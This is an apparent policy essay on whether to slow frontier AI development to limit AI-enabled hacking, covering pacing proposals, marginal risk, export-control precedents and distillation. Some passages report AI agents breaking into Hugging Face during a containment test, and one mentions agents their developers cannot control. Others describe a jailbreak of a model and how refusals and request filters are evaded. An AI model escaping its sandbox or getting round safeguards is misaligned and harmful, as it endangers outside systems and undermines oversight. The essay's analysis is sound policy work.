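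Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race at the time. He also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model for them, can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing, paid a fraction of what the company's employees beside them earn, would eventually apply for jobs there. This is a good reason to distrust the arrangement, but even if Amodei is wrong about evaluators, he could still be right that the world needs more time.

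### Altman, Hassabis and the AI Futures Project

Altman wants to slow down to give society time to harden, and this is the reason most relevant to hacking. Hardening a computer system means closing the openings that an attacker could use. Amodei mainly wants time for AI developers to fix their models, whereas Altman's reason also covers hospitals, banks and everyone else who runs software.

According to Business Standard, Hassabis wrote in July that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of them, and he proposed an industry-wide standards body to test frontier models before release. The body could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. OpenAI's Pachocki similarly argued in September that the industry must either keep its alignment and monitoring work up with AI progress or coordinate to slow down.

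The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability get built in a given jurisdiction. They are mainly concerned with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They published four options in August, a week after the employees' letter, and called them tentative.

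The simplest way to slow the frontier is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to run models for customers. A looser rule might reserve 70% of the computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Few would want to give away work that makes their models more capable, so auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

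Instead of setting these quotas, the government could forbid companies to use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after they finished training it. (Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.) Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would cap the risk each company creates, as estimated by independent assessors, but they warn that it would be hard to run well. Even a cap that sounds strict could allow a lot of risk. Under their example of 1% existential risk per month, a company that stayed just below the limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11%.

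These are proposals for regulation, so they support restraint but not a voluntary pact. The group thinks the US government could impose pacing today with little preparation. Existing models would stay in use, and the quota for customers might lead companies to sell more access to them.

### The argument in four steps

These positions can be combined into an argument about public tools:

1. Nobody can recall a capability once it is in an open-weight model that people have downloaded.
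2. The gravest risks come from capabilities that nobody has built yet, among them automated AI research and agents that their developers cannot control.
3. Open-weight models take months to catch up with the frontier, and defenders can use those months to prepare.
4. If the frontier slows, the next wave of public capability will therefore arrive later, and defenders will have longer to prepare.

The claim about recall is true of open-weight models but only partly true of hosted ones. On its own, it is a reason not to publish weights and has little bearing on how fast to train. Combined with the lag between frontier and open-weight models, it is also a reason to slow training. If open-weight developers match each frontier model about half a year later, a dangerous capability that a company builds will be publicly available by then, in a form that cannot be recalled.

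The central uncertainty is how much worse the next capabilities will be. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the cyber risks of Mythos-class models "will not be the last", that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI were perhaps not far behind. The gap between the leading US models and open-weight ones in writing exploits for well-protected software is already evidence of a large step in hacking capability.

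The evidence about automated AI research is weaker. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards it but are less sure how much it would speed up AI development or how severe the risks would be. Business Standard reports that OpenAI says AI does not yet improve itself fully autonomously, although agents can complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

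No slowdown can undo the ability of today's models to find software vulnerabilities. The case for slowing therefore depends on the next gains in capability being more dangerous, either in degree (more exploits that work against well-protected software) or in kind (agents that attack targets nobody chose). These gains may hardly matter to a company with weak passwords and old software, because a person with little skill could break in using the models of late 2025, but they matter more to organisations that can keep today's attackers out.

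The step about preparation time conflates the time before the public gets a capability with the gap between the leader's model and the open-weight one. Suppose a US company would finish a model in January and an open-weight developer would match it in July, but the US company decides to finish in April instead. If the open-weight developer relies completely on copying the leader, its model slips to October. The public gets the capability three months later, but the gap is still six months. If the open-weight developer doesn't rely on the leader at all, it still publishes in July. The slowdown then gains no time, and any defenders who would have had early access to the US model lose three of their six months with it.

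Slowing training can therefore give defenders more time before a capability exists, but it cannot lengthen the period when only defenders have it. Holding back a finished model while defenders use it could lengthen that period. Lifland and colleagues expect US pacing to slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that these companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help. If so, part of their progress depends on the leader, which would put the real result somewhere between July and October.

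### What a delay is worth

One objection is that each new generation will spread too. Attackers who get a dangerous tool in October instead of July can still use it from then on.

Whether a delay prevents harm depends on when defenders can start preparing. Suppose a new public model allows ten extra serious break-ins a month until defenders finish a set of repairs that takes a year, for a total of 120. If they can't begin until the model is public, a three-month delay only postpones those break-ins. If they begin now, they will have done a quarter of the work when the model arrives, and the total falls to 90. But if the delay leads them all to postpone their repairs by three months, the total is still 120.

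Amodei's 2023 question is the right test here too, and for software security it has an answer. Companies can use the time to install existing patches, replace equipment that no longer gets any, and search their code with the models they already have. They can't find flaws that only a stronger model would detect. For those, early access to the finished model would help defenders more than a later start to its training.

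Some people who take the risks seriously want to use the time gained by a slowdown without holding back existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, several of them at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would have the government set thresholds in advance for when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. If a company crossed one, incentives would push it to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want more work on technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing research this way outweigh the drawbacks.

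A slowdown could do a lot of harm on Amodei's own assumptions. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so if a one-year slowdown delayed those cures by a year, many people would die who would otherwise have lived. He has to believe that the reduction in risk outweighs those deaths. Defenders would also have to wait longer for better tools.

Other advocates think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align an AI far more capable than people. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects an international agreement would be necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. Amodei called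 a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in November, when he proposed principles for legislation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that good practice and moderate caution would be enough.

This disagreement matters less for hacking than for losing control of AI. A hospital can make real progress patching its computers in three months. If Lifland is right, three months of alignment work would achieve very little, and a pact might help computer security while hardly reducing the danger that led its supporters to propose it.

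### Marginal risk

Whether to restrain a particular model depends on its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already allow. If H(T) is the harm we should expect when attackers have the set of tools T, the marginal risk of releasing a model m is

H(T and m) − H(T).

Suppose attackers using today's public tools would carry out 1,000 serious break-ins a year. A developer wants to publish the weights of a model slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3. It could do real damage, but most attackers who could run it could already run Kimi K3, so the number of break-ins might rise only to 1,010. If the model also helped small companies find their own flaws, publishing it could easily be the better choice. Now suppose the developer has a model that reliably takes full control of an up-to-date browser, which no open-weight model can do. If publishing it would raise the number to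 1,600, the marginal risk is 600 break-ins a year, which favours holding it back. One can therefore support releasing the weak model and withholding the strong one on the same principle.

The marginal risk of a model falls when someone else releases a substitute. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to account for this, allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If ten releases in a row each increase the expected harm by 5%, no single release looks alarming, but together they increase it by 63%. A developer that compares its model only with last month's tools will miss the cumulative increase.

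The reasoning also applies poorly to agents that escape control. An attacker who already has one good hacking tool gains little from a second. But if one company's agents break into other people's systems, it is no safer for another company to run agents that might do the same, because each set of agents can do its own damage. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to relax the safeguards on internal tests.

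Marginal risk also explains why companies might want a pact. Suppose three companies finish equally strong models in the same month, and releasing any one of them would add 600 break-ins a year. If two companies release theirs anyway, the third adds almost no break-ins by releasing its own, so each can truthfully say that holding back alone would be pointless. If all three hold back, they prevent all 600 break-ins a year until a developer outside the pact releases a substitute.

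## The case that restraint comes too late

Some critics think a substitute will always turn up before a delay has done much good. Uren, who writes a security newsletter, in June called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren took them to mean that nobody could still confine the capability to well-meaning users, and he agreed.

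As evidence, he cited in part how quickly Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, had followed the frontier models. It came out in late January 2026, two months after Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. Independent evaluators found it competitive on structured hacking tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. He also thinks safeguards on hosted models can't achieve much, because they can't detect a user's intent. He wants governments to put less effort into safeguards and export bans and more into securing public and private systems, to prepare for a world where everyone runs a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

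Uren conceded in June that attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign. Kimi K3, released weeks later, completed a whole simulated attack once in ten runs, so the evidence for his argument is now stronger.

Critics often add other complaints to this one. Four claims tend to run together, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
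|---|---|
| Restraint is futile | Attackers who can't get a model find a substitute that serves their purpose before defenders can make use of the delay |
| It harms defenders | Going without the model costs defenders more protection than it costs attackers ability |
| It is self-serving | The rules burden newcomers more than the leading companies, which give up little themselves |
| It diverts effort | Money, staff or political attention would go to security if nobody spent them on restriction |

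The claims can conflict. If everyone will soon have an equivalent model, withholding one can't protect the leading companies from competition for long or do defenders much lasting harm.

### Who gains from a slowdown

The suspicion that the leaders want to protect themselves comes from both sides of US politics. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, who said that Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that entrench the companies already ahead. If their unreleased models are that frightening, he told the companies, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Rahm Emanuel, once Barack Obama's chief of staff, also wondered whether the companies wanted to stifle competition, according to Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down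 the race?*

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with the regulation Amodei wants, and that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to his business. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. These ties are a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose and pay the evaluators, but they aren't evidence about whether the models are dangerous.

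The complaint about costs is stronger against a law than against a voluntary pact. An audit that costs $5 million would take half the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 million and 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. A pact binds only the companies that join it, so a newcomer could stay out and use the slowdown to catch up. But Amodei does want a law. *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay* (Parks, 2026) reports that in November he called for five central elements of AI legislation. One would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Congress could reduce the burden on small companies by applying the rules only to the most capable models, though an open-weight developer that reached that level would still have to comply.

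It is hard to tell how much Anthropic is giving up. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company announced its six-week delay 11 days after a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history. It may have waited until it had the money. But it has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and compliance work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, which is a large reassignment if the aim is only to look responsible.

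Sacks also says the companies fear enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. This partly undercuts his own case, because if he is right, the companies have a selfish reason to mean what they say about slowing down.

*We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, focuses more on who gets to decide. On 12 June Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable model. The White House then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not easily comply otherwise. Anthropic had recently clashed with the government over military uses of its AI, and the Stimson Center worries that officials could use safety controls to punish companies that displease them. It also warns that foreign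 customers may switch to Chinese models if they see Washington cut off access at will.

This is a serious drawback of restricting access, and it would remain even if the restrictions stopped every attacker. The objection applies less to slower training because slower training doesn't give anyone the power to decide who may use an existing model.

### Objections from Beijing and Washington

The Chinese government objects to the terms of the slowdown. Amodei asked Washington to end sales of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to Chinese buyers, and to do more against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's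 essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026).

The complaint is fair. Amodei wants China to negotiate about speed while the US tries to lengthen its lead, and he says openly that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. But the complaint only supports a more equal agreement. It doesn't show that slowing down would fail, or that China would be safer without a slowdown.

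Trump refuses to slow down because he thinks the US would lose its lead. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said the day after Amodei's September essay. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he agreed some regulation was needed but gave no details, and thought winning would itself help address the risks. He later called the warnings a hoax.

Being ahead in AI would help the US government in some contests, such as espionage, but it wouldn't protect an American hospital from someone using a model anyone can download. It didn't protect Hugging Face either, because the agents that broke in came from an American company.

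In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that consensus on federal regulation was "almost unimaginable this year". Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes to pass a law, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

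### Whether restriction displaces repair

The Stimson Center argues that governments and companies are putting a lot of money and attention into limiting access while neglecting the systems attackers would target. Finding flaws with Mythos doesn't get them fixed, and the people who process flaw reports often can't keep up with the ones they already have. An executive order of 2 June set up federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, but included only vague measures to improve security. The administration also proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

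The neglect may well be real, but the cut is poor evidence that restriction causes it. The same administration opposes a slowdown, and nothing suggests it would have spent the $700 million on patching if it had never screened a model.

Restricting a model and repairing software can also support each other. In April Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies that run critical infrastructure so they could find and patch their own flaws, and it donated money and free use of its models for security work. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. So the disagreement is mostly about what happens after the first few months, and whether anyone will do the repairs that are supposed to justify the delay.

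### Building agents that attack in order to defend

A different objection is that defenders need the very capabilities that a cautious company might avoid building. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, start from the economics of crime. An attacker who wants money doesn't need a reliable agent. An attempt is worth making when

p × V > c,

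where p is the chance of success, V is what a success brings in and c is the cost of trying. Suppose a break-in brings in $1,000. If an attempt takes $500 of a skilled person's time, the attacker has to succeed more than half the time. If an agent makes the attempt for $2, one success in 500 covers the cost. Small companies and obscure programs that were never worth a skilled attacker's time then become worth attacking. (The formula leaves out the risk of arrest, which gives criminals a reason not to try thousands of targets carelessly.)

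Zhuo and colleagues doubt that safeguards inside the models will prevent this. Developers can remove exploits from the training data, but a model that reasons well about code can work out attacks it has never seen. Developers can also train a model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Filters on single requests miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. Limits on access stop working once equivalent models are widely available.

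People who argue that restraint comes too late conclude that defenders should train attacking agents first, in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real networks. An exploit either works there or doesn't, so developers can reward an agent for success and let it discover methods nobody has written down. Defenders would then use the results to write patches and tests.

This is an argument for building the capability, and so against a long halt in training, but not for giving the agents to everyone. Zhuo and colleagues would grade each version by its measured ability, keep the most dangerous ones inside audited ranges and release only separate agents that detect and repair flaws. The released agents may still help attackers, because an agent that explains a flaw well enough to repair it also shows an attacker where to start.

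The best argument against the plan is an incident that happened five months after its publication, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of this kind. Until developers can show that their isolation works, a stronger attacking agent endangers outsiders even before anyone misuses it.

### Strong encryption in the 1990s

US controls on encryption are a precedent for the claim that restraint is futile once a capability is public. In the early 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had to register as an arms dealer and obtain an export licence before he could publish his encryption program online. But strong encryption was already public. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon circulated abroad.

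The controls did affect people who used whatever came with their software. American companies sold foreign customers versions with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. A computer testing a million keys a second could try them all in under 13 days. With the 128-bit keys allowed inside the US, the same search would take far longer than the age of the universe. Netscape offered both kinds of web browser, but the stronger one was so awkward to get that many Americans used the weak one too. A federal judge ruled in Bernstein's favour in 1996, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to fall back on the weak export-grade encryption.

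The controls failed to stop anyone determined to have strong encryption, and they left ordinary users less safe. But they also delayed its use in everyday products for years, so restricting something already public can still have an effect when most people take the convenient option. Stricter safeguards on hosted models might similarly stop some careless attackers, while a committed criminal group would download an open-weight model, much as people downloaded PGP.

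The encryption precedent is a good guide to published open-weight models but a poor one to whether rivals can quickly build the next frontier model. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on a home computer, and a good programmer could write an equivalent from published mathematics. Strengthening encryption also took little extra computing power, because each extra bit in the key doubles an attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. By contrast, each step up in AI capability requires the developer to use multiplicatively more computing power, as ChinaTalk notes, and Chinese developers are short of chips.

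### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The second precedent is closer to the subject because it involved hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on exports of weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls on software connected with "intrusion software", largely to keep surveillance tools from repressive governments.

The wording reached much further, as Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* explains, covering any technology involved in developing intrusion software, which could mean almost any related code. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015, security companies and independent researchers protested. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) describes one of their examples, in which a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's product but can't warn the company until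 the US government grants an export licence. Victims of malicious software might also have needed a licence to share samples with people who could help. A critic told SC Magazine that the rule would hurt well-meaning researchers more than criminals, who would ignore it.

These examples were hypothetical, and the US government withdrew the proposal before it took effect. But the controls had some effects elsewhere. Japan's rules were so difficult to comply with that HP pulled out of a 2015 contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate flaws in phones and report them to the makers.

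The Obama administration went back to renegotiate, and in December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and the response to security incidents (Grooten 2017, *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*). According to a commentary in The Hill, the change also made clear that ordinary software updates were exempt. Correcting the text had taken four years, during which the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete would double ten times at the rate AISI estimated in February.

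This is better evidence that badly worded restrictions harm defenders than that all restrictions are futile. The controls gave governments some power over companies they could identify. In 2016 Italy revoked the general licence that let Hacking Team, a seller of surveillance software, export outside the EU, so the company had to seek permission for individual sales. Frontier developers are also easy to identify, and they depend on data centres that are hard to hide, whereas a researcher can write an exploit on a laptop and email it abroad. A pact that slowed training would not restrict researchers sharing exploits, but a rule against "offensive cyber capability" in any AI model could harm defenders as the earlier controls did.

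### Whether the next capability will spread as fast

Neither precedent shows how long an open-weight developer will need to match a model that doesn't exist yet. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, that open models lag by six to nine months, and infers that an open version of Mythos will be widely available within a year. Mythos was announced in April, so Lambert's range ends in January 2027. That estimate could easily be right. But the ability most worth delaying, writing exploits for well-protected software, has also spread the least.

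Uren's desktop scenario is further off, because Kimi K3 is still far too large to run on a desktop computer. Developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models, so desktops will probably run similarly capable models eventually, but how soon that happens affects whether a few months of preparation are worth having.

Uren's account of Operation Endgame is a good reply to his own claim, in the same newsletter, that the battle is unwinnable. In the operation, police shut down the servers and software that criminals use to spread malware. One such service, Bumblebee, was back within five months of its takedown in May 2024, and another returned within three. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn, but he doesn't consider the operations failures, because criminals have to spend time rebuilding and become warier of each other.

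A temporary obstacle can therefore be worth the trouble, even in Uren's view. But while police can raid a criminal service again when it returns, a developer cannot take back weights that a rival has published. A slowdown can delay each capability only once, and the length of the delay depends on how fast rivals would have developed that capability without the leader's help.

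## Whether a slower frontier slows the models that follow it

A company that trails the leader can copy some of the leader's results and skip experiments that the leader has shown to fail. The effect of a slowdown depends on how much of this "fast following" occurs. Chinese companies are the rivals that matter most for public tools, because they publish the strongest open-weight models.

### Ways of following

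Distillation is the best-documented way that later models draw on frontier models. A developer sends many prompts to one model and trains another model on the answers. Much of this is legitimate. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers customers tools for it and that the Allen Institute for AI used it to build an open model, Olmo 3. In the disputed kind, called adversarial distillation, a developer trains on answers from a competitor's model without permission.

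Distillation saves money because a follower can train on a frontier model's successful solutions without paying for the failed attempts. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that US companies use more than half of their computing power for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model a goal, such as solving a maths problem, and lets it experiment until it succeeds. When DeepSeek trained one of its small models on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

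Chinese companies have distilled US models on a large scale. In February Anthropic reported that three of them had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to LawAI. In September it counted more than 180 million messages collected by five companies in five months. The FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA made a similar accusation on 8 September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). If the leader trains more slowly, distillers have a weaker model to learn from, and if it withholds a finished model, they can't learn from that model until its release.

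A follower can also copy published or rumoured methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although its makers had published little. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Just knowing that it was possible helped them. Slower research gives rivals fewer breakthroughs to copy. Withholding a finished model conceals less, because researchers talk and change jobs, and announcing the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, already shows rivals what is possible.

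Training environments spread more slowly. These are collections of automatically scored practice tasks used for reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk notes that frontier companies pay a premium for the newest ones, and that sellers often offer them to others for far less some months later. Withholding a model doesn't interfere with these sales, but slower training might if the leading companies order new environments later.

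Followers can also steal a leader's model weights or research secrets. A slower leader has less worth stealing, but a finished model remains a target for as long as the company keeps it internal. Even a follower that steals nothing and has no access to the leader's models can repeat proven work with fewer resources, because it knows which approach succeeded and can use efficiency improvements that the leader lacked on its first attempt. These savings are limited, though. Epoch AI found that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

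Slower training by the leader eventually weakens all these channels, whereas withholding finished models mainly weakens distillation. Neither does much to stop Chinese companies from following each other. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays the view that DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and others close much of the remaining gap with further training of their own.

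### How much distillation explains

In July Anthropic argued that distillation could bring Chinese companies within a few months of the US frontier but not level with it. Copying lets them build better models than their chips would otherwise allow, but it cannot give them a capability that no US model has shown. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, apparently agrees. He banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, and LatePost, a Chinese outlet, paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best keep closing the gap and that it would be hard to truly surpass the leader that way. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* also mentions a report that he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

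Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, since a crackdown on distillation would hurt its cheapest competitors. But it has also accepted a cost, as it expects its own defences to reduce its revenue by perhaps 5–7%.

The main objection is that copied answers only get a model started. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone who distils models at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which a follower has to do for itself. Chinese companies distil because it is cheaper and easier than hiring experts to write training data, and they could hire the experts if they had to. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that the benefits can be massive for a skill the follower can't yet train, but that most distillation is routine work such as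 cleaning up existing data. A count of 180 million messages is therefore a poor measure of how many months the Chinese companies saved.

Epoch AI takes a position between the two sides. It tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It doubts that companies short of chips close the remaining gap by inventing better methods, because testing them also takes computing power and the leaders can copy whatever the followers publish.

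US companies have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. It also points out that hiding the reasoning does little to protect programming skill. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer sees every action. A distiller can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it. Writing exploits, the skill most relevant to attackers, is a kind of programming and is therefore one of the hardest skills to keep from distillers.

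### Six months behind, or fourteen

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. In an April essay, Epoch also found a roughly constant lag for open-weight models, as expected given that many of them are Chinese.

Even a measured lag depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a Chinese model scores 100 in July, and US models scored 95 in January and 105 in April. The Chinese model is between three and six months behind, because it beats the January model but not the April one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 would instead fit a smooth line through the scores, though this can hide a sudden change of pace. Rankings are even less reliable. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September, although it had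 not become less capable.

Epoch also dates models by their public release, but US companies often keep their best models internal for months before release. ChinaTalk offers a personal estimate that the true US lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu gave the same reason for thinking the gap might be widening.

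ChinaTalk's estimate of the lag without fast following starts from work by the Institute for Progress. The top US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give the US companies a lead of about 13 months. The Institute estimates that adversarial distillation shortens this lead by 6.5 months, which leaves a lag close to the one Epoch measures. ChinaTalk suspects that the other ways of following shorten it slightly more, which fits its estimate of a 13 to 14 month lag without any fast following.

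The agreement between these numbers is encouraging but fragile. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months by this estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* values a tenfold advantage at one to two years, which would make a 16-fold advantage worth 14 to 29 months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the US advantage at only about fivefold. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would be worth 7.5 months, which is so close to the measured lag that there would be almost no gap for following to explain. However, it compares the two countries' total computing power, while ChinaTalk's figure compares the leading companies, which is probably the better comparison. So the measured lag of six or seven months is fairly firm, but the 13 or 14 months is a reasonable guess that could be wrong by a factor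 of two in either direction.

### Holding finished models for longer

In one of the two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considers, US companies keep building models at full speed but test each one for longer before releasing it. If following US models saves Chinese companies about six months, and US companies hold each model for six more months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two sides may hardly change.

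Suppose a US company finishes a model in month 0. A Chinese company matches it seven months after its release, or in month 14 if the release comes too late to help. The Chinese company immediately publishes the weights of its own model.

| US company holds the model for | US release | Open-weight match | Gap between finished models | Gap between released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | month 0 | month 7 | 7 months | 7 months |
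| 6 months | month 6 | month 13 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | month 12 | month 14 | 14 months | 2 months |
| 15 months | month 15 | month 14 | 14 months | Chinese model is first by 1 month |

Holding a finished model back for six months delays the open-weight model by six months, so the gap between released models stays the same. But the gap between finished models grows, which gives the developer, and any defenders it lets in early, 13 months with the capability instead of seven. A second six months achieves much less, because by then the Chinese company has almost reached the capability on its own, and the developer only loses customers by waiting longer.

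The table overstates the delay from holding back, because it assumes that the Chinese company gets no help before the release. In practice, the company can distil older models, hire people who know how the new one works or steal the weights. If it would catch up in month 10 without the new model, a six-month hold would delay it by only three months.

Mythos is a partial test because Anthropic held it back from February to June 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a forecast by IAPS, a US think tank, that China would match it in February 2027. That is a year after the hold began but only eight months after it ended, about what one would expect if followers mostly learn from releases. A Zhipu co-founder predicted a match before the end of 2026. Both dates are forecasts, though, and Mythos was an unusually large step, which could by itself explain a longer wait.

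### Slowing the research itself

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, the government limits US companies' computing power for research, or their use of AI to automate that research. ChinaTalk expects the companies to lose a good part of their lead, but probably not all of it. At 3.25 months per doubling, a US company that gave up half of its computing power would eventually lose about three months of its lead. With a tenfold cut, it would lose almost 11 months. The AI Futures Project's looser rule leaves 5% of computing power for anything other than customers and published safety work. That would be roughly a tenfold cut for a company that now uses half of its computing power to make its models more capable.

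Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats the same problem mathematically. The follower's progress each month has two parts:

progress = own research + δ × gap,

where the gap is the leader's capability minus the follower's, and δ is the share of it that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan calls the second part diffusion. It is fast when the leader is far ahead and fades as the follower draws level and has less left to learn.

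Suppose the follower is 30 units of capability behind and both sides advance 5 units a month, which makes the lag six months. One of the follower's 5 units comes from its own research and 4 come from diffusion, so δ is 4/30, or about 13%. If the leader stops, one might expect the follower to catch up in six months. But diffusion shrinks along with the gap, and catching up takes

ln(1 + 4/1) / δ ≈ 12 months,

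where 4/1 is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. This is Gan's first main result: a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lag in months suggests.

The second concerns a leader that slows without stopping. The follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. It does overtake a slower leader, unless that leader first reaches the finish, which in Gan's model is an AI better than human scientists in every field. The next table applies his equation, with constant speeds, to a capability 30 units beyond the leader's present level.

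| Follower's own research | Leader's speed | Leader has the capability | Follower has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a month | 5 units a month | month 6 | month 12 |
| 1 unit a month | 2 units a month | month 15 | month 20 |
| 1 unit a month | 0.5 units a month | month 60 | month 38 |
| 4 units a month | 5 units a month | month 6 | month 12 |
| 4 units a month | 2 units a month | month 15 | month 14 |

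When the follower depends heavily on the leader, a leader that slows from 5 units to 2 delays the follower by about eight months and stays in front. If the leader slows to 0.5 units, the follower overtakes it but still arrives 26 months later than it would have, because it has to do the last stretch alone. The slowdown delays a mostly self-sufficient follower by less than two months, and that follower takes the lead. Before the slowdown, both kinds of follower are six months behind and moving at the same speed, so measuring the lag more accurately wouldn't show which kind China is.

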